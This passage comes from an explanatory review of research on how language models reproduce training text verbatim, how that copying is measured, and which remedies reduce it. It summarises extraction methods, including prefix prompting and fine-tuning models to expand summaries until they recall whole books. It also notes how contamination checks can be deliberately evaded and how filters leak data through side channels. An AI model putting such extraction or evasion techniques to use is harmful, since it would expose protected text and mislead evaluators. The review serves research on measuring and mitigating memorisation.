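These percentages represent 377 completed passages from the training data and 91 from later text at 10 tokens, compared with 37 and one at 50 tokens. (The false-positive rates are slightly higher than the simple shares because the formula adds one.) About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens could therefore be chance, since the model completed that many passages it had never seen. The single false positive at 50 tokens turned out to contain text from before the cut-off, so the real rate of chance completions at that length was closer to zero than the table suggests.

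Cooper and colleagues then used the probabilities as scores, which let them set the false-positive rate at about 0.1 per cent for both lengths. A 10-token ending had to have a probability above 0.95 to qualify, because the model gave probabilities close to 1 to several endings that were not in its training data. For a 50-token ending, a probability of nine in a million was enough. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they estimated that 1.06 per cent of the passages were memorised when they tested 10-token endings and 2.64 per cent when they tested 50-token endings, even though the model completed far fewer of the longer endings exactly.

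### What this means for 50-character matches

At three to four characters per token, 50 characters are about 12 to 17 tokens, which is much closer to the 10-token endings than to the 50-token ones. The Wikipedia results therefore suggest that a fluent model could produce a substantial share of the shortest matches in the 2024 test without having memorised the passages, but few of the matches longer than 150 to 200 characters. The longest match from each of the eleven models was above that range.

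This is only an inference, and subtracting 24 per cent from every overlap rate would be a mistake. OLMo 2 was a base model that was given 50 tokens of the original passage, while the chat models started from a request. The original text limits what can plausibly come next, which makes the ending easier to predict. But OLMo 2 had to produce one particular ending, whereas a chat model's reply could match any page in 10 terabytes of text, which makes chance matches much more likely. Neither study shows which difference matters more.

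The results also do not support any exact threshold at which a match stops being common phrasing and becomes a copy. Cooper and colleagues tested endings of every length from 1 to 50 tokens. The model got single-token endings right for 65 per cent of passages from the training data and 58 per cent of later ones. Both rates fell as the endings became longer, but the rate for later passages fell faster. Longer matches are therefore better evidence of memory than shorter ones.

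The method also depends on good controls. Too many passages will count as memorised if the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, and too few will if the controls contain text from before the cut-off. Cooper and colleagues found 12 controls containing such text. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent under the strictest setting. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might bring it out.

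### Text that models complete after its removal

Models can also complete text exactly when it was deleted from the data before they were trained. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted the completed 50-token sequences from the training data, trained new models from scratch and repeated the test. The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences.

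The result depended heavily on how thoroughly the researchers cleaned the data. The 40 per cent figure comes from deleting only exact copies. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five tokens in a row with one of the sequences, only about 1 per cent of the completions remained. The completions that remained after the weaker filter included famous quotations, while those that remained after the strictest one were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

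Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a few randomly chosen sequences that the new models could still complete. They found near-copies of every one, which the filter had missed because of small differences. They found no case of what they call "creative generalization", in which a model produces the text without similar text or an obvious pattern to follow.

The usual way to decide whether a text was in the training data is to look for shared strings of a fixed length. OpenAI used 50 characters when it checked whether test questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data, and Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3. Liu and colleagues, whose main target was this method, showed that a developer could deliberately evade it. They took a recent text of about 1,000 characters, made many copies with about half the tokens replaced at random, and trained existing models on the copies. Even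 a model with half a billion weights could then reproduce the original word for word.

Cooper and colleagues argue that such results are no reason to distrust extraction as evidence of memorisation. They count near-copies of a passage as training data for that passage, so in their view a model that trained on near-copies and then completes the original has memorised it. They add that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-copies before treating the sequences as unseen.

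The two groups disagree less than this suggests, and Percy Liang of Stanford University is an author of both papers. Liu and colleagues had already pointed to near-copies. Their findings are a serious problem for proving that a developer trained a model on one particular file, but they matter much less for judging whether a paragraph about black holes came from a model's memory, because the model could have learned it from several slightly different copies. Completions that depend only on a pattern are a source of false positives, but a matched comparison can account for them, because a model that can count in Roman numerals will also do so in unseen text.

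### How to test encyclopedia requests

Nobody has yet published a comparison matched by subject for requests for encyclopedia articles. Zamaraeva et al. and *StoryScope* checked for chance matches with other papers or stories, but those usually had different subjects. Two independent articles about black holes would share many names and standard definitions, so comparing one of them with a text on another subject would underestimate how often such articles match by chance.

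A better control would be a new article about the same subject. Researchers could choose 300 subjects and pay knowledgeable people to write an encyclopedia article about each, without consulting existing articles or using a chat model. They would keep these articles off the web, ask a chat model for an article about each subject, and measure the reply's longest match with the Wikipedia article and with the new one. The model cannot have memorised the new article, so matches with it would show how often two writers use the same words for the same facts. Each reply would be compared with two articles of similar length, so neither the model's style nor the amount of text searched could explain a difference between the matches.

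The longest matches with the new articles could serve as the control scores in the formula for the p-value. With 300 control scores, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/301, or about 0.3 per cent. Each subject should count only once, even if the model writes several articles about it, because all of them may repeat the same memorised paragraph. The researchers would also have to check the new articles for sentences from older pages. An expert who has read Wikipedia's article many times may repeat parts of it without noticing, which would lead the researchers to underestimate how much the model has memorised.

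Researchers should report results for a range of match lengths. Suppose 60 per cent of the replies shared a string of at least 50 characters with the Wikipedia article, and 45 per cent shared one with the new article. Most matches of that length would then probably be common phrasing. If the figures for at least 150 characters were 8 per cent and zero, nearly all of those matches would probably come from memory. Researchers could use such figures to choose a threshold according to how many false positives they would accept.

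The researchers could also include subjects that came into existence after the model's training cut-off. The training data would contain nothing about these subjects, so the prompts would have to supply the facts. To keep the comparison fair, the prompts for older subjects would have to supply facts too. Short notes would be a better way to supply them than full sentences, which the model might copy. With an open model such as OLMo, the researchers could confirm that the older articles were in the training data and the newer ones were not.

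The same design would work for tutorials, though chance matches would probably be more common. The new tutorials would show how much of the matching code is standard.

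## How do ordinary requests compare with deliberate attempts at extraction?

A newspaper can show that a chat model continues its articles for hundreds of words, and the model's developer can show that this almost never happens in ordinary chats. Both can be right, because the newspaper has measured whether the model can reproduce text (its capability) and the developer has measured how often it does so in ordinary use (its propensity).

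A capability test gives only a lower limit on how much memorised text a model can reproduce, because a better method might extract more. Propensity is an average over a set of requests, so it changes with the requests, as the gap between encyclopedia articles and stories shows. A model with a low propensity may have memorised very little, or it may hold a lot of text that its users rarely see. In the second case, it could start copying more if its developer changed the post-training or its users made different requests. A tester has to run both kinds of test on the same model to tell these cases apart.

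### The PropMe experiment

Barmina and colleagues did this with a procedure they call PropMe. They tested three base models and searched the complete training data of each. Comma, which has 7 billion weights, was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. For its successor, DFM Decoder, they searched both Common Pile and the Danish collection Dynaword. The third model, OLMo 3, has 32 billion weights and was trained on Dolma 3, which contains about 6 trillion tokens.

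Each model wrote continuations in five settings. Only the last is a deliberate attempt at extraction.

| Setting | What the model received |
|---|---|
| No prompt | Only the marker that signals the start of a document |
| One word | The same marker and one very common word, such as "The" |
| Everyday sentence | A sentence from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers |
| Related sentence | A sentence from a source the model had not seen, chosen to be close to its training data |
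| Prefix | The first 50 tokens of a training document |

An everyday sentence that also occurs in the training data would work like a short prefix, so the researchers removed all such sentences. For OLMo 3 they discarded 826 of 2,000, which shows how easily a short sentence matches text in a dataset that large.

For each setting, the researchers generated 10,000 continuations for each of the four pairings of a model with a collection, or 200,000 across all settings. The models generated up to 256 new tokens per continuation at a temperature of 0.7. For sentences and prefixes, each set of 10,000 consisted of ten continuations for each of 1,000 prompts.

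The researchers searched for matches with their own program, SimpleTrace. Unlike OLMoTrace, it lets a match run past the end of a sentence, and it joins two overlapping matches only if the combined string also occurs in the training data. When the researchers tested it on 360 passages from the three collections, it found the exact text every time. On Dolma 3, it was also about 19 times as fast as their reconstruction of OLMoTrace, whose code is not public.

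### A score for propensity

To compare an ordinary setting with the prefix test, Barmina and colleagues calculate a propensity score. Let $f_p$ be the rate of copying in the ordinary setting and $f_c$ the rate with prefixes. The score is

$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

If the model copies nothing in either setting, the score is 0. A score of 0.5 means that it copied the same amount in both, and a higher score means that it copied more without the prefixes than with them.

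For example, when OLMo 3 received prefixes, 9.0 per cent of its continuations contained a match of at least 50 tokens. After everyday sentences, 0.8 per cent did, so the score for everyday sentences is 0.8/(0.8 + 9.0), or about 0.08. With no prompt, the rate was 41.4 per cent, so the score is 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or about 0.82.

The score does not measure how much a model copies. Rates of 0.2 and 0.4 per cent give a score of 0.33, and so do rates of 20 and 40 per cent. The score is also unstable when both rates are low. If the first rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, the score rises to 0.43, whereas a rise from 20 to 20.1 per cent hardly changes it. Barmina and colleagues therefore report the rates next to every score, and for most purposes the rates are more informative.

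### What the models reproduced

The table gives the share of continuations that contained a match of at least 50 tokens. It excludes matches in which the model just kept repeating the same phrase.

| Model and data searched | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
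| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

Prefixes produced long copies roughly 11 to 25 times as often as everyday sentences did, and related sentences produced them two to seven times as often. At least one of the ten continuations contained a long match for 3.3 to 7.2 per cent of the everyday sentences, 10.7 to 16.2 per cent of the related sentences and 21.1 to 35.9 per cent of the prefixes. A user who regenerates a reply several times is therefore more likely to receive copied text than the single-reply rate suggests.

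The rates without a prompt are probably high because a base model with no prompt can begin any document, and training has made the openings of much-repeated documents especially likely. The prefixes, by contrast, came from documents chosen at random, and a model has not memorised most of its training documents. DFM Decoder is an exception, at 1.9 per cent, because without a prompt it mostly wrote Danish, which seldom matches an English collection.

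This result also means that OLMo 3's 9.0 per cent cannot be the limit of what the model can reproduce, since a model is capable of anything it does without being asked to. The figure comes from applying one method to a random sample of documents. Barmina and colleagues conclude that such a test does not set an upper bound on copying in other settings.

### Licences, code and templates

The researchers examined 100 matching continuations for each model and setting, taking complete copies first and then the longest partial ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them into categories, and the researchers checked its work. Without a prompt, about half of Comma's matches were licences and code, and many of the others were pages built from a template. For OLMo 3, 72 of the 100 were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Danish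 newspapers, such as sale and auction announcements. Everyday sentences sometimes led to passages from the Bible.

Code accounts for most of OLMo 3's extreme figure. About 82 per cent of what it wrote without a prompt looked like code. Excluding outputs that looked like code, 8.7 per cent of those written without a prompt contained a long match, compared with 6.3 per cent of those that followed prefixes.

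The researchers measured duplication by counting how often the first 50 tokens of each long match occurred in the training data. The median was 10 to 149 occurrences in Common Pile, 18 to 71 in Dolma 3, and 4 or 5 in Dynaword, depending on the setting.

Some of the text was rare, however. Comma's rate is still 6.6 per cent without a prompt and 5.1 per cent with prefixes when the count includes only matches whose first 50 tokens occur once in Common Pile. Under the same restriction, OLMo 3's rate is 0.4 per cent in both settings. That drop is hard to interpret because Dolma 3 often contains several nearly identical documents, so few passages of any kind occur in it only once.

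### Why the chat models' figures were so much higher

When models were prompted with ordinary sentences, fewer than 3 per cent of their continuations contained a long match. The chat models of 2024 had average overlap rates of 7 to 15 per cent, and more than 27 per cent for encyclopedia articles. These figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other.

The overlap rate is a share of characters, while Barmina and colleagues report a share of continuations. They also require a match of 50 tokens, whereas the 2024 test required only 50 characters. A 1,000-character reply with five separate 60-character matches therefore has an overlap rate of 30 per cent but adds nothing to the PropMe figure.

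The threshold strongly affects PropMe's results. When the researchers lowered it from 50 tokens to 20, the rate after everyday sentences rose from 0.4–0.9 per cent to 7.7–15.1 per cent. Twenty tokens are about 60 to 80 characters, still more than the 2024 test required. At a stricter threshold of 100 characters, only about 2.5 per cent of the chat models' replies in the 2024 test contained a match, which is much closer to the rates in PropMe.

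In an earlier experiment, Nasr and colleagues gave open models random five-token pieces of Wikipedia and measured the share of the output that fell within matches of at least 50 tokens, the longer threshold. That share was between 0.16 and 1.4 per cent of tokens, which again suggests that much of the difference comes from counting short matches.

The remaining differences could raise or lower the figures. PropMe searched the full training data instead of a web snapshot, and it tested base models instead of chat models. Most importantly, its prompts were isolated sentences. A base model given "I left my umbrella on the train" may continue with a story, a language exercise or a forum post, whereas asking a chat model for an encyclopedia article about water specifies both genre and subject.

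PropMe contained no writing requests, so it did not test the finding that requests for reference articles and tutorials lead to more copying than requests for stories. Its higher rate of long copies after related sentences is compatible with that finding, because those sentences were closer to the training data than the everyday ones. But they also differed in source and subject, so closeness may not explain the higher rate.

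### A disputed test with plot summaries

Researchers have used deliberate methods to recover long parts of books from deployed chat models. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked whether a writing task could have a similar effect. They used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to teach GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand scene summaries into full scenes, as a writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries from 81 books that were not used in the fine-tuning.

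Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o copied little. The longest run of words it shared with any of the 81 books was 26 words, or roughly 150 characters. This is evidence about its propensity to copy, since it was asked for a passage in a named author's style and given a summary of a real scene from that author's book. The result agrees with the finding that requests for fiction rarely produce long copies.

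After fine-tuning, single replies contained runs of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Liu and colleagues infer that the books were already in the weights and that fine-tuning made the models more likely to output them. They found a comparable effect after fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, but almost none after fine-tuning on synthetic text.

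They report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. They generated 100 replies to each summary and marked every word of the book that belonged to a matching run of at least five words in any reply. The share of marked words is the book's coverage. Even at 90 per cent coverage, a user could not read nine-tenths of the book from the replies alone, because the matching pieces are spread across thousands of replies and mixed with text that is not in the book. The user would need a copy of the book to find the pieces and put them in order.

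The main objection is that five-word matches are too short to show memorisation, even when many are pooled, because two writers can easily produce the same five words in a row. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent, but no reply shared more than 20 words in a row with the scene it was expanding. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4 per cent, although it never matched more than 26 words in a row.

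The summaries may also have supplied some of the matching words. Liu and colleagues removed any run of five or more words that a match shared with the prompt, but a model can also reassemble words scattered through the prompt. Suppose a novel contains "Anna and Peter walked back to the lighthouse" and the summary says that Anna returns with her brother Peter to the old lighthouse after dark. A model that has never seen the novel could write the same eight words, and the whole match would count because the summary shares no run of five words with it. This could have happened in the study because the summaries kept the order of events and contained, on average, 57 per cent of the proper nouns in a scene.

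A third objection is that the study lacks a matched comparison with books that could not have been in the models' training data, such as novels published after training ended. The experiment with synthetic text does not provide this comparison, because it changes the text used to train the model during the experiment, but not whether the model had already been trained on the book being tested.

In the first of two checks in the current version of the paper, Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with replies that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1 per cent, against 0.9 per cent when they compared the books with each other. The difference is probably due to the volume of text, since 100 replies per scene add up to about 100 times the length of a book. The actual results were well above both figures, averaging 35.2 per cent for books by the author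 used in fine-tuning and 48.5 per cent for books by other authors.

This shows that chance matches alone cannot explain the averages, but it does not rule out help from the summaries, because a summary of one book does not contain the names and events of another. For the second check, the researchers measured how much of the scene's wording, names and meaning the summary contained, and tested whether this predicted the longest matching run. Across 73,170 combinations of scene and model, it hardly did, with every correlation between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long runs, but the check did not cover the short runs that also count towards coverage.

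The long runs are therefore the convincing part of the study. A model could not reconstruct 460 consecutive words from a summary, so the text must have come from its weights. How much of a typical book the models had memorised remains uncertain. The counting method was generous, so 85 to 90 per cent is best read as an upper estimate.

### Lessons for tests that use writing tasks

A better control is possible. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers have used for training, with control books by the same authors. In two of the pairs, both books belonged to the same series and shared characters. The researchers scored passages from both books in each pair and counted a passage as memorised only if it scored above a threshold set with the control. For the novel *Killer Instinct*, almost all the scores fell within the control's range,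 so the test gave essentially no evidence of memorisation. The researchers measured the model's probabilities without asking it to write anything, but testers could pair books in the same way for a writing task.

Such a control matters more when the request is more detailed. The short requests of 2024, such as "Write an encyclopedia article about water", largely avoid leakage because they give the model almost none of the article's wording. Leakage is more of a problem with a detailed brief that includes names, facts and an outline, and the 2024 scoring rule would not fully correct for it because the rule ignores scattered words.

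The choice of text to search also matters. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest runs from their fine-tuned models. An exact search missed about 90 per cent of the runs longer than 150 words, but ignoring capital letters and punctuation reduced that to about 13 per cent. An exact search of web text, like the one in 2024, could therefore miss much of what a model copies from novels. GPT-4o's low result before fine-tuning is reassuring here because that comparison used the books themselves.

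A tester who compares each reply only with the text its prompt was based on will also miss some copying. Of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 39.9 per cent came from a different scene in the same book. In Barmina and colleagues' tests with prefixes, only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of the continuations reproduced the next 50 tokens of the document the prefix came from, while 9.0 to 13.6 per cent contained a long match from somewhere in the training data.

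## What reduces the copying, and what does each remedy leave behind?

Users can ask a chat model for original wording. The company running the service can check replies before sending them or change how the model selects each word, and a developer can change the training. Each of these can reduce copying, but most also interfere with text that the user needs word for word.

### Why zero overlap is the wrong target

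Commands and quotations have to be exact, and a physics article may need the standard definition of a unit. A model that avoided every existing string of 50 characters would have to reword all of these, and some would then be wrong.

Copying does the most harm when the user mistakes a long passage of someone else's prose for new writing. When the exact words are useful, as in a command or quotation, it makes more sense to keep them and name the source. A test of a remedy should therefore measure how much text matches the web and also check whether commands still work and quotations are still accurate. No study appears to have done all three for encyclopedia articles and tutorials.

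### Asking for original text

Aerni and colleagues repeated part of their 2024 test with two system prompts. They adapted the first from the one Anthropic used for Claude 3 Opus in its own chat product. It covers matters such as answer length and how to handle controversial topics, but not originality. The second told the model to write text "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet", so that a search for a few words of the reply would find nothing.

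The test used 220 prompts from 11 tasks, including encyclopedia articles and tutorials, and left out the Reddit prompts and the film and book reviews to save money. The standard assistant prompt lowered the overlap rate slightly for all the models, so people using chat products in 2024 may have received a little less copied text than the main results suggest. Asking for original text usually lowered the rate more. The average rate fell from about 16 to about 6 per cent for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least 3 percentage points for the GPT and Claude models.

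Long copies were harder to prevent. Matches longer than about 100 characters were as common with the standard prompt as without it. Demanding originality made long matches rarer and shortened the longest ones, but the models still occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters with either prompt.

An average can fall this much while the worst cases remain because a model is far less likely to depart from a strongly memorised passage than from a stock phrase. Suppose an instruction doubles the chance of departing from the existing wording at each token. If each token of a 15-token phrase had a probability of 0.9, that probability drops to 0.8, and the chance of producing the whole phrase falls from about 21 to 3.5 per cent. If each token of a 200-token passage had a probability of 0.9999, the chance of producing the whole passage falls only from about 98 to 96 per cent. Most matches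 in the 2024 test were short, so the average mainly reflects them.

A model told not to copy can't search the web for its own sentences, so it can't reliably check whether it has followed the instruction. For a configuration file, the instruction conflicts with the request, because the user needs the standard settings.

An instruction can also suppress quotations that the user wants. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) told the open chat model Tulu 3 8B not to reproduce its training data. In creative writing, the share of 11-word sequences that also appeared in the Pile, a large training collection, fell only from 8.7 to 8.4 per cent. But when asked for the opening of a well-known book or poem that is out of copyright, the model gave it correctly 17.3 per cent of the time, down from 28.0 per cent without the instruction.

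### Checking replies against an index

A company can use a program to check each reply against an index of existing text before the user sees it. If the program finds a long enough match, it can block the reply, show the source or have the passage rewritten.

GitHub's Copilot can do either of the first two. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot compares a possible suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with an index of all public repositories on the site. Users or their organisations choose whether to allow matching suggestions. If they allow them, Copilot records the addresses of the matching files and any licence it finds, so the programmer can credit the source or remove the code. GitHub says less than 1 per cent of suggestions match.

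GitHub introduced blocking first, in June 2022, for matches of at least 150 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks. When it announced the references later that year in *Preview* (2022), GitHub acknowledged that blocking "doesn't address all use cases". A programmer who needs a standard piece of code is better served by a suggestion with a link and licence information than by no suggestion.

The check can miss copied code. Its index leaves out code published elsewhere, and GitHub updates the index only every few months. Copilot also doesn't check a suggestion that the programmer has altered. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) adds that the coding agent, which works in the background without a programmer watching, cannot block matches, even if an organisation has chosen to block them. The agent keeps the code and highlights it in its session logs, so the warning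 is useful only if somebody reads the logs.

Google's Gemini API can stop a reply partway and give "RECITATION" as the reason. According to *GenerateContentResponse*, a Google reference page for developers, a reply can also cite copied text by giving the start and end of each "recited" passage, a web address and, for code, a licence. The documentation does not specify how long a match must be to stop a reply, or which texts Google searches.

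Google's *Troubleshooting guide* advises developers who hit the stop to make the prompt as unique as possible and raise the temperature. A more specific request may well help, because it is less likely to fit one well-known page. The evidence for raising the temperature is weaker, since the 2024 test found almost no difference between 0 and 0.7. If each token had a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, the highest value in the guide, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 would cut the chance of completing a 50-token run from about 93 to 61 per cent. If each token had a probability of 0.9999, the model would still complete the run more than 99 per cent of the time at temperature 1.

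Filters also stop replies that users have good reason to want. In the forum post *finishReason*, a developer describes a legal assistant, built on a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, that summarises contracts and official reports. Its replies were repeatedly cut off for recitation, although users had uploaded the documents themselves. In an older thread, *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, the reply to a routine request for PHP database code was stopped for the same reason. These are individual complaints and don't show how often filters make this mistake. A filter could avoid some of these stops by ignoring text that also appears in the prompt, as the 2024 scoring rule does.

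A filter's minimum match length determines how often it acts. With the same index as the 2024 test, a filter set to 100 characters would have stopped about one reply in 40, and one set to 30 characters would have stopped nearly every reply. Copilot's filter, set to 150 characters, would catch any of the eleven models' longest matches if the text were in the index, but it would ignore most of the matching text counted in the overlap rates.

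Exact filters, like exact searches, also miss near-copies, because a few changed words can break a long match into pieces shorter than the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more near-copies, but also more stock phrases and standard commands. Aerni and colleagues add that filters are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an outsider learns about the training data by observing when the filter acts.

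### Rewriting the copied passages

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that rewrites long passages that match protected texts and refuses to answer only as a last resort. It stores every 25-character run of those texts in a Bloom filter, a compact record that can report a false match but never misses a string it contains. The program joins overlapping matches in a reply, so 26 consecutive matches make a 50-character quotation.

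When a quotation exceeds the permitted length, a second model receives the reply and a list of the copied strings, and rewrites them. The program then checks the new version and repeats the process if necessary. If a long quotation remains after a set number of rounds, the system can decline to answer. Declining ensures that no word-for-word quotation above the limit from the indexed texts reaches the user, even one with different spacing, punctuation or capital letters, because the program ignores these differences when it compares texts.

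To test BloomScrub, the researchers gave a model the first 200 tokens of news articles. On one set of articles, the longest match with the original continuation was 542 characters, and adding a system prompt did not change this. BloomScrub reduced it to 54. The score for factual questions about the articles fell only from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, though ratings for relevance and faithfulness also fell slightly. An older method, which prevents the model from completing any forbidden string as it writes, reduced the longest match to 73 characters but lowered the factual score to 45.0 per cent.

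These prompts were attempts at extraction, so the results don't show how well the system would work on ordinary requests. Testing on news also favours rewriting, because a journalist's sentence usually has many good alternatives, whereas a model told to reword a server's configuration file might break it. The full name of an institution may also exceed the limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the rewriting model could leave such names in place while it changed the words around them.

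### Keeping close to a safer model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, while the model is choosing each token. It runs the main model alongside a much smaller "safe" model, trained only on public-domain or openly licensed text. If the main model gives a token a very high probability and the safe model gives it a very low one, the main model may be reproducing a passage that was not in the safe model's training data.

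For each possible next token $y$, the program combines the main model's probability $p_r(y)$ with the safe model's probability $p_s(y)$:

$$p^*(y) \propto p_s(y)^{1-w}\, p_r(y)^{w}$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The program keeps the mixture as close to the main model as it can without exceeding a set limit on how far the mixture departs from the safe model. Suppose there are only two candidate words, and the main model gives the memorised one a probability of 0.999 while the safe model gives it 0.001. With $w = 0.5$, each word gets a probability of 0.5. If this happens at several points, the copied passage soon breaks off.

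The program saves unused budget for later tokens, and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like memorised text. In tests with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, the method removed up to 75 per cent of the difference in copying between the main model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the main model, it took about 10 per cent longer than using that model alone.

This remedy addresses only the copying of protected text. Wikipedia is openly licensed, so a safe model may well have trained on it. If both models had memorised the passage about black holes, their outputs would match word for word, and the program would allow the copy.

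The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, shows that the guarantee is empty at the setting its inventors used, because the budget grows with every token. For a reply of 200 tokens, it reaches 600 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. A passage's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under the safe model, is the budget the program would need to reproduce it with certainty. Vijayavallabh tested 758 protected passages of 64 tokens each. Their median surprisal was 204.8 nats, and all were below 600.

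The reductions that He and colleagues measured are still valid, but the guarantee is empty, so a company could not rely on it as proof that a passage won't appear. Vijayavallabh instead proposes generating several complete replies with the safe model and choosing the best. With 64 drafts, no text can become more than 64 times as probable as it was under the safe model, however long the reply. However, producing the drafts takes a lot of computation, and the quality of the reply depends entirely on the safe model, which is the weaker one.

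### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

A developer can instead train the model itself to copy less. In their ParaPO method, Chen and colleagues first find passages that a model has memorised. They took a million web documents, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared the next 32 tokens it generated with the original. They kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely and had a larger model paraphrase each.

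They then trained the model to prefer the paraphrase $y$ to the original $x$, using a standard technique called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original.

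In a second version, the system prompt acts as a switch for copying. Each training pair comes with the system prompt "Copying: No" or "Copying: Yes", and with "Yes" the original becomes the preferred text. The researchers also mixed in ordinary preference data to preserve the model's other abilities.

The table gives the main results in per cent. The web and book columns come from a targeted test and show how often a model, given the opening of a passage, closely reproduced what followed. The creative column comes from an untargeted test and shows the share of 11-word sequences in stories, poems and speeches that also appear in the Pile. Higher is better in the last column, because there the user has asked for the opening of a famous text.

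| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| The same with ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, chat model | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| The same with ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| With the switch and mixed data, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| With the switch and mixed data, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

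ParaPO reduced copying in creative writing, even though it trained models only on web passages. Two unlearning methods, which train a model to forget a chosen collection, cut the book figure for Llama almost to zero but left the figure for its creative writing nearly unchanged. ParaPO also reduced long matches more than short ones, which is desirable because a remedy should leave ordinary phrases alone. In Tulu 3's stories, the share of matching 11-word sequences fell from 7.5 to 3.8 per cent, while the share for five-word sequences hardly changed.

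The simple version left the models almost unable to quote. It also lowered Llama's scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning by about three to five points, although Qwen 2.5 7B did slightly better at mathematics afterwards. Setting the switch to "Yes" restored quotation, but creative writing then contained as much matching text as before. With the switch set to "No", Tulu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

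One setting for a whole reply also doesn't suit many ordinary requests. A news article needs exact quotations inside new prose, and a tutorial needs exact commands between original explanations. Chen and colleagues tested neither kind of request and used only models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so ParaPO's effect on the requests that led to most copying in 2024 is unknown.

Tulu 3 copied much less than the Llama base model even before ParaPO, so ordinary post-training can also help. But Lu and colleagues had found that three other models wrote less original text after training on human preferences, so the effect probably depends on the training recipe.

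The same technique can make a model copy more. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) rewarded Llama 2 7B Chat for quoting Wikipedia in answers to real questions from Google users. The share of 25-character strings in its answers that appeared in Wikipedia rose from 34.9 to 54.5 per cent, and the answers matched the reference answers slightly better. In one example, the original model said that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, while the retrained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, partly in Wikipedia's words.

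They argue that a reader can check a quotation more easily than a paraphrase. This is reasonable for facts, but only if the reader can see which words are quotations and where they come from. Otherwise, a model trained to quote would give users more of the unmarked copying that the other remedies try to prevent.

Training a model on more text removes little of what it has memorised. Barmina and colleagues gave Comma and its successor, DFM Decoder, the same openings from Comma's original training data. DFM Decoder's extra training, mostly on Danish text, had made long matches only about a sixth less common. A third of the new mixture came from the original data, which probably slowed the forgetting.

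### Removing duplicates before training

Models are more likely to memorise repeated passages, so developers can remove duplicates from the training data. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, this cut copying in unprompted text by about nine-tenths. Removing duplicates is one of the few remedies that keep passages out of the model's weights. Its effect when users request encyclopedia articles or tutorials is untested, because the main experiments gave the model either no prompt or the opening of a document.

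Removing duplicates works best on accidental repetition, such as a page that a crawler saved many times, and less well on text that people repeat on purpose. A famous quotation appears in thousands of articles that otherwise have little in common, so a program that compares whole documents will keep them all. A program that deletes repeated strings would find the quotation, but it would leave a gap in almost every article. Both kinds of program can miss slightly different versions of a configuration file. Removing duplicates also did not help with the most-copied sequences that Carlini and colleagues tested.

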